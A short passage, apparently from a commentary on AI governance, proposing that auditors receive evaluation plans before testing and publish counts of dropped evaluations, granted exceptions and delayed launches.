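Chan and colleagues accept that some measures are too sensitive to publish and suggest sharing them only with auditors or governments. The auditor could still publish the number of evaluations the company dropped, exceptions it granted and launches it delayed. To make those counts reliable, the auditor should receive the evaluation plan before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which results will be inconvenient.
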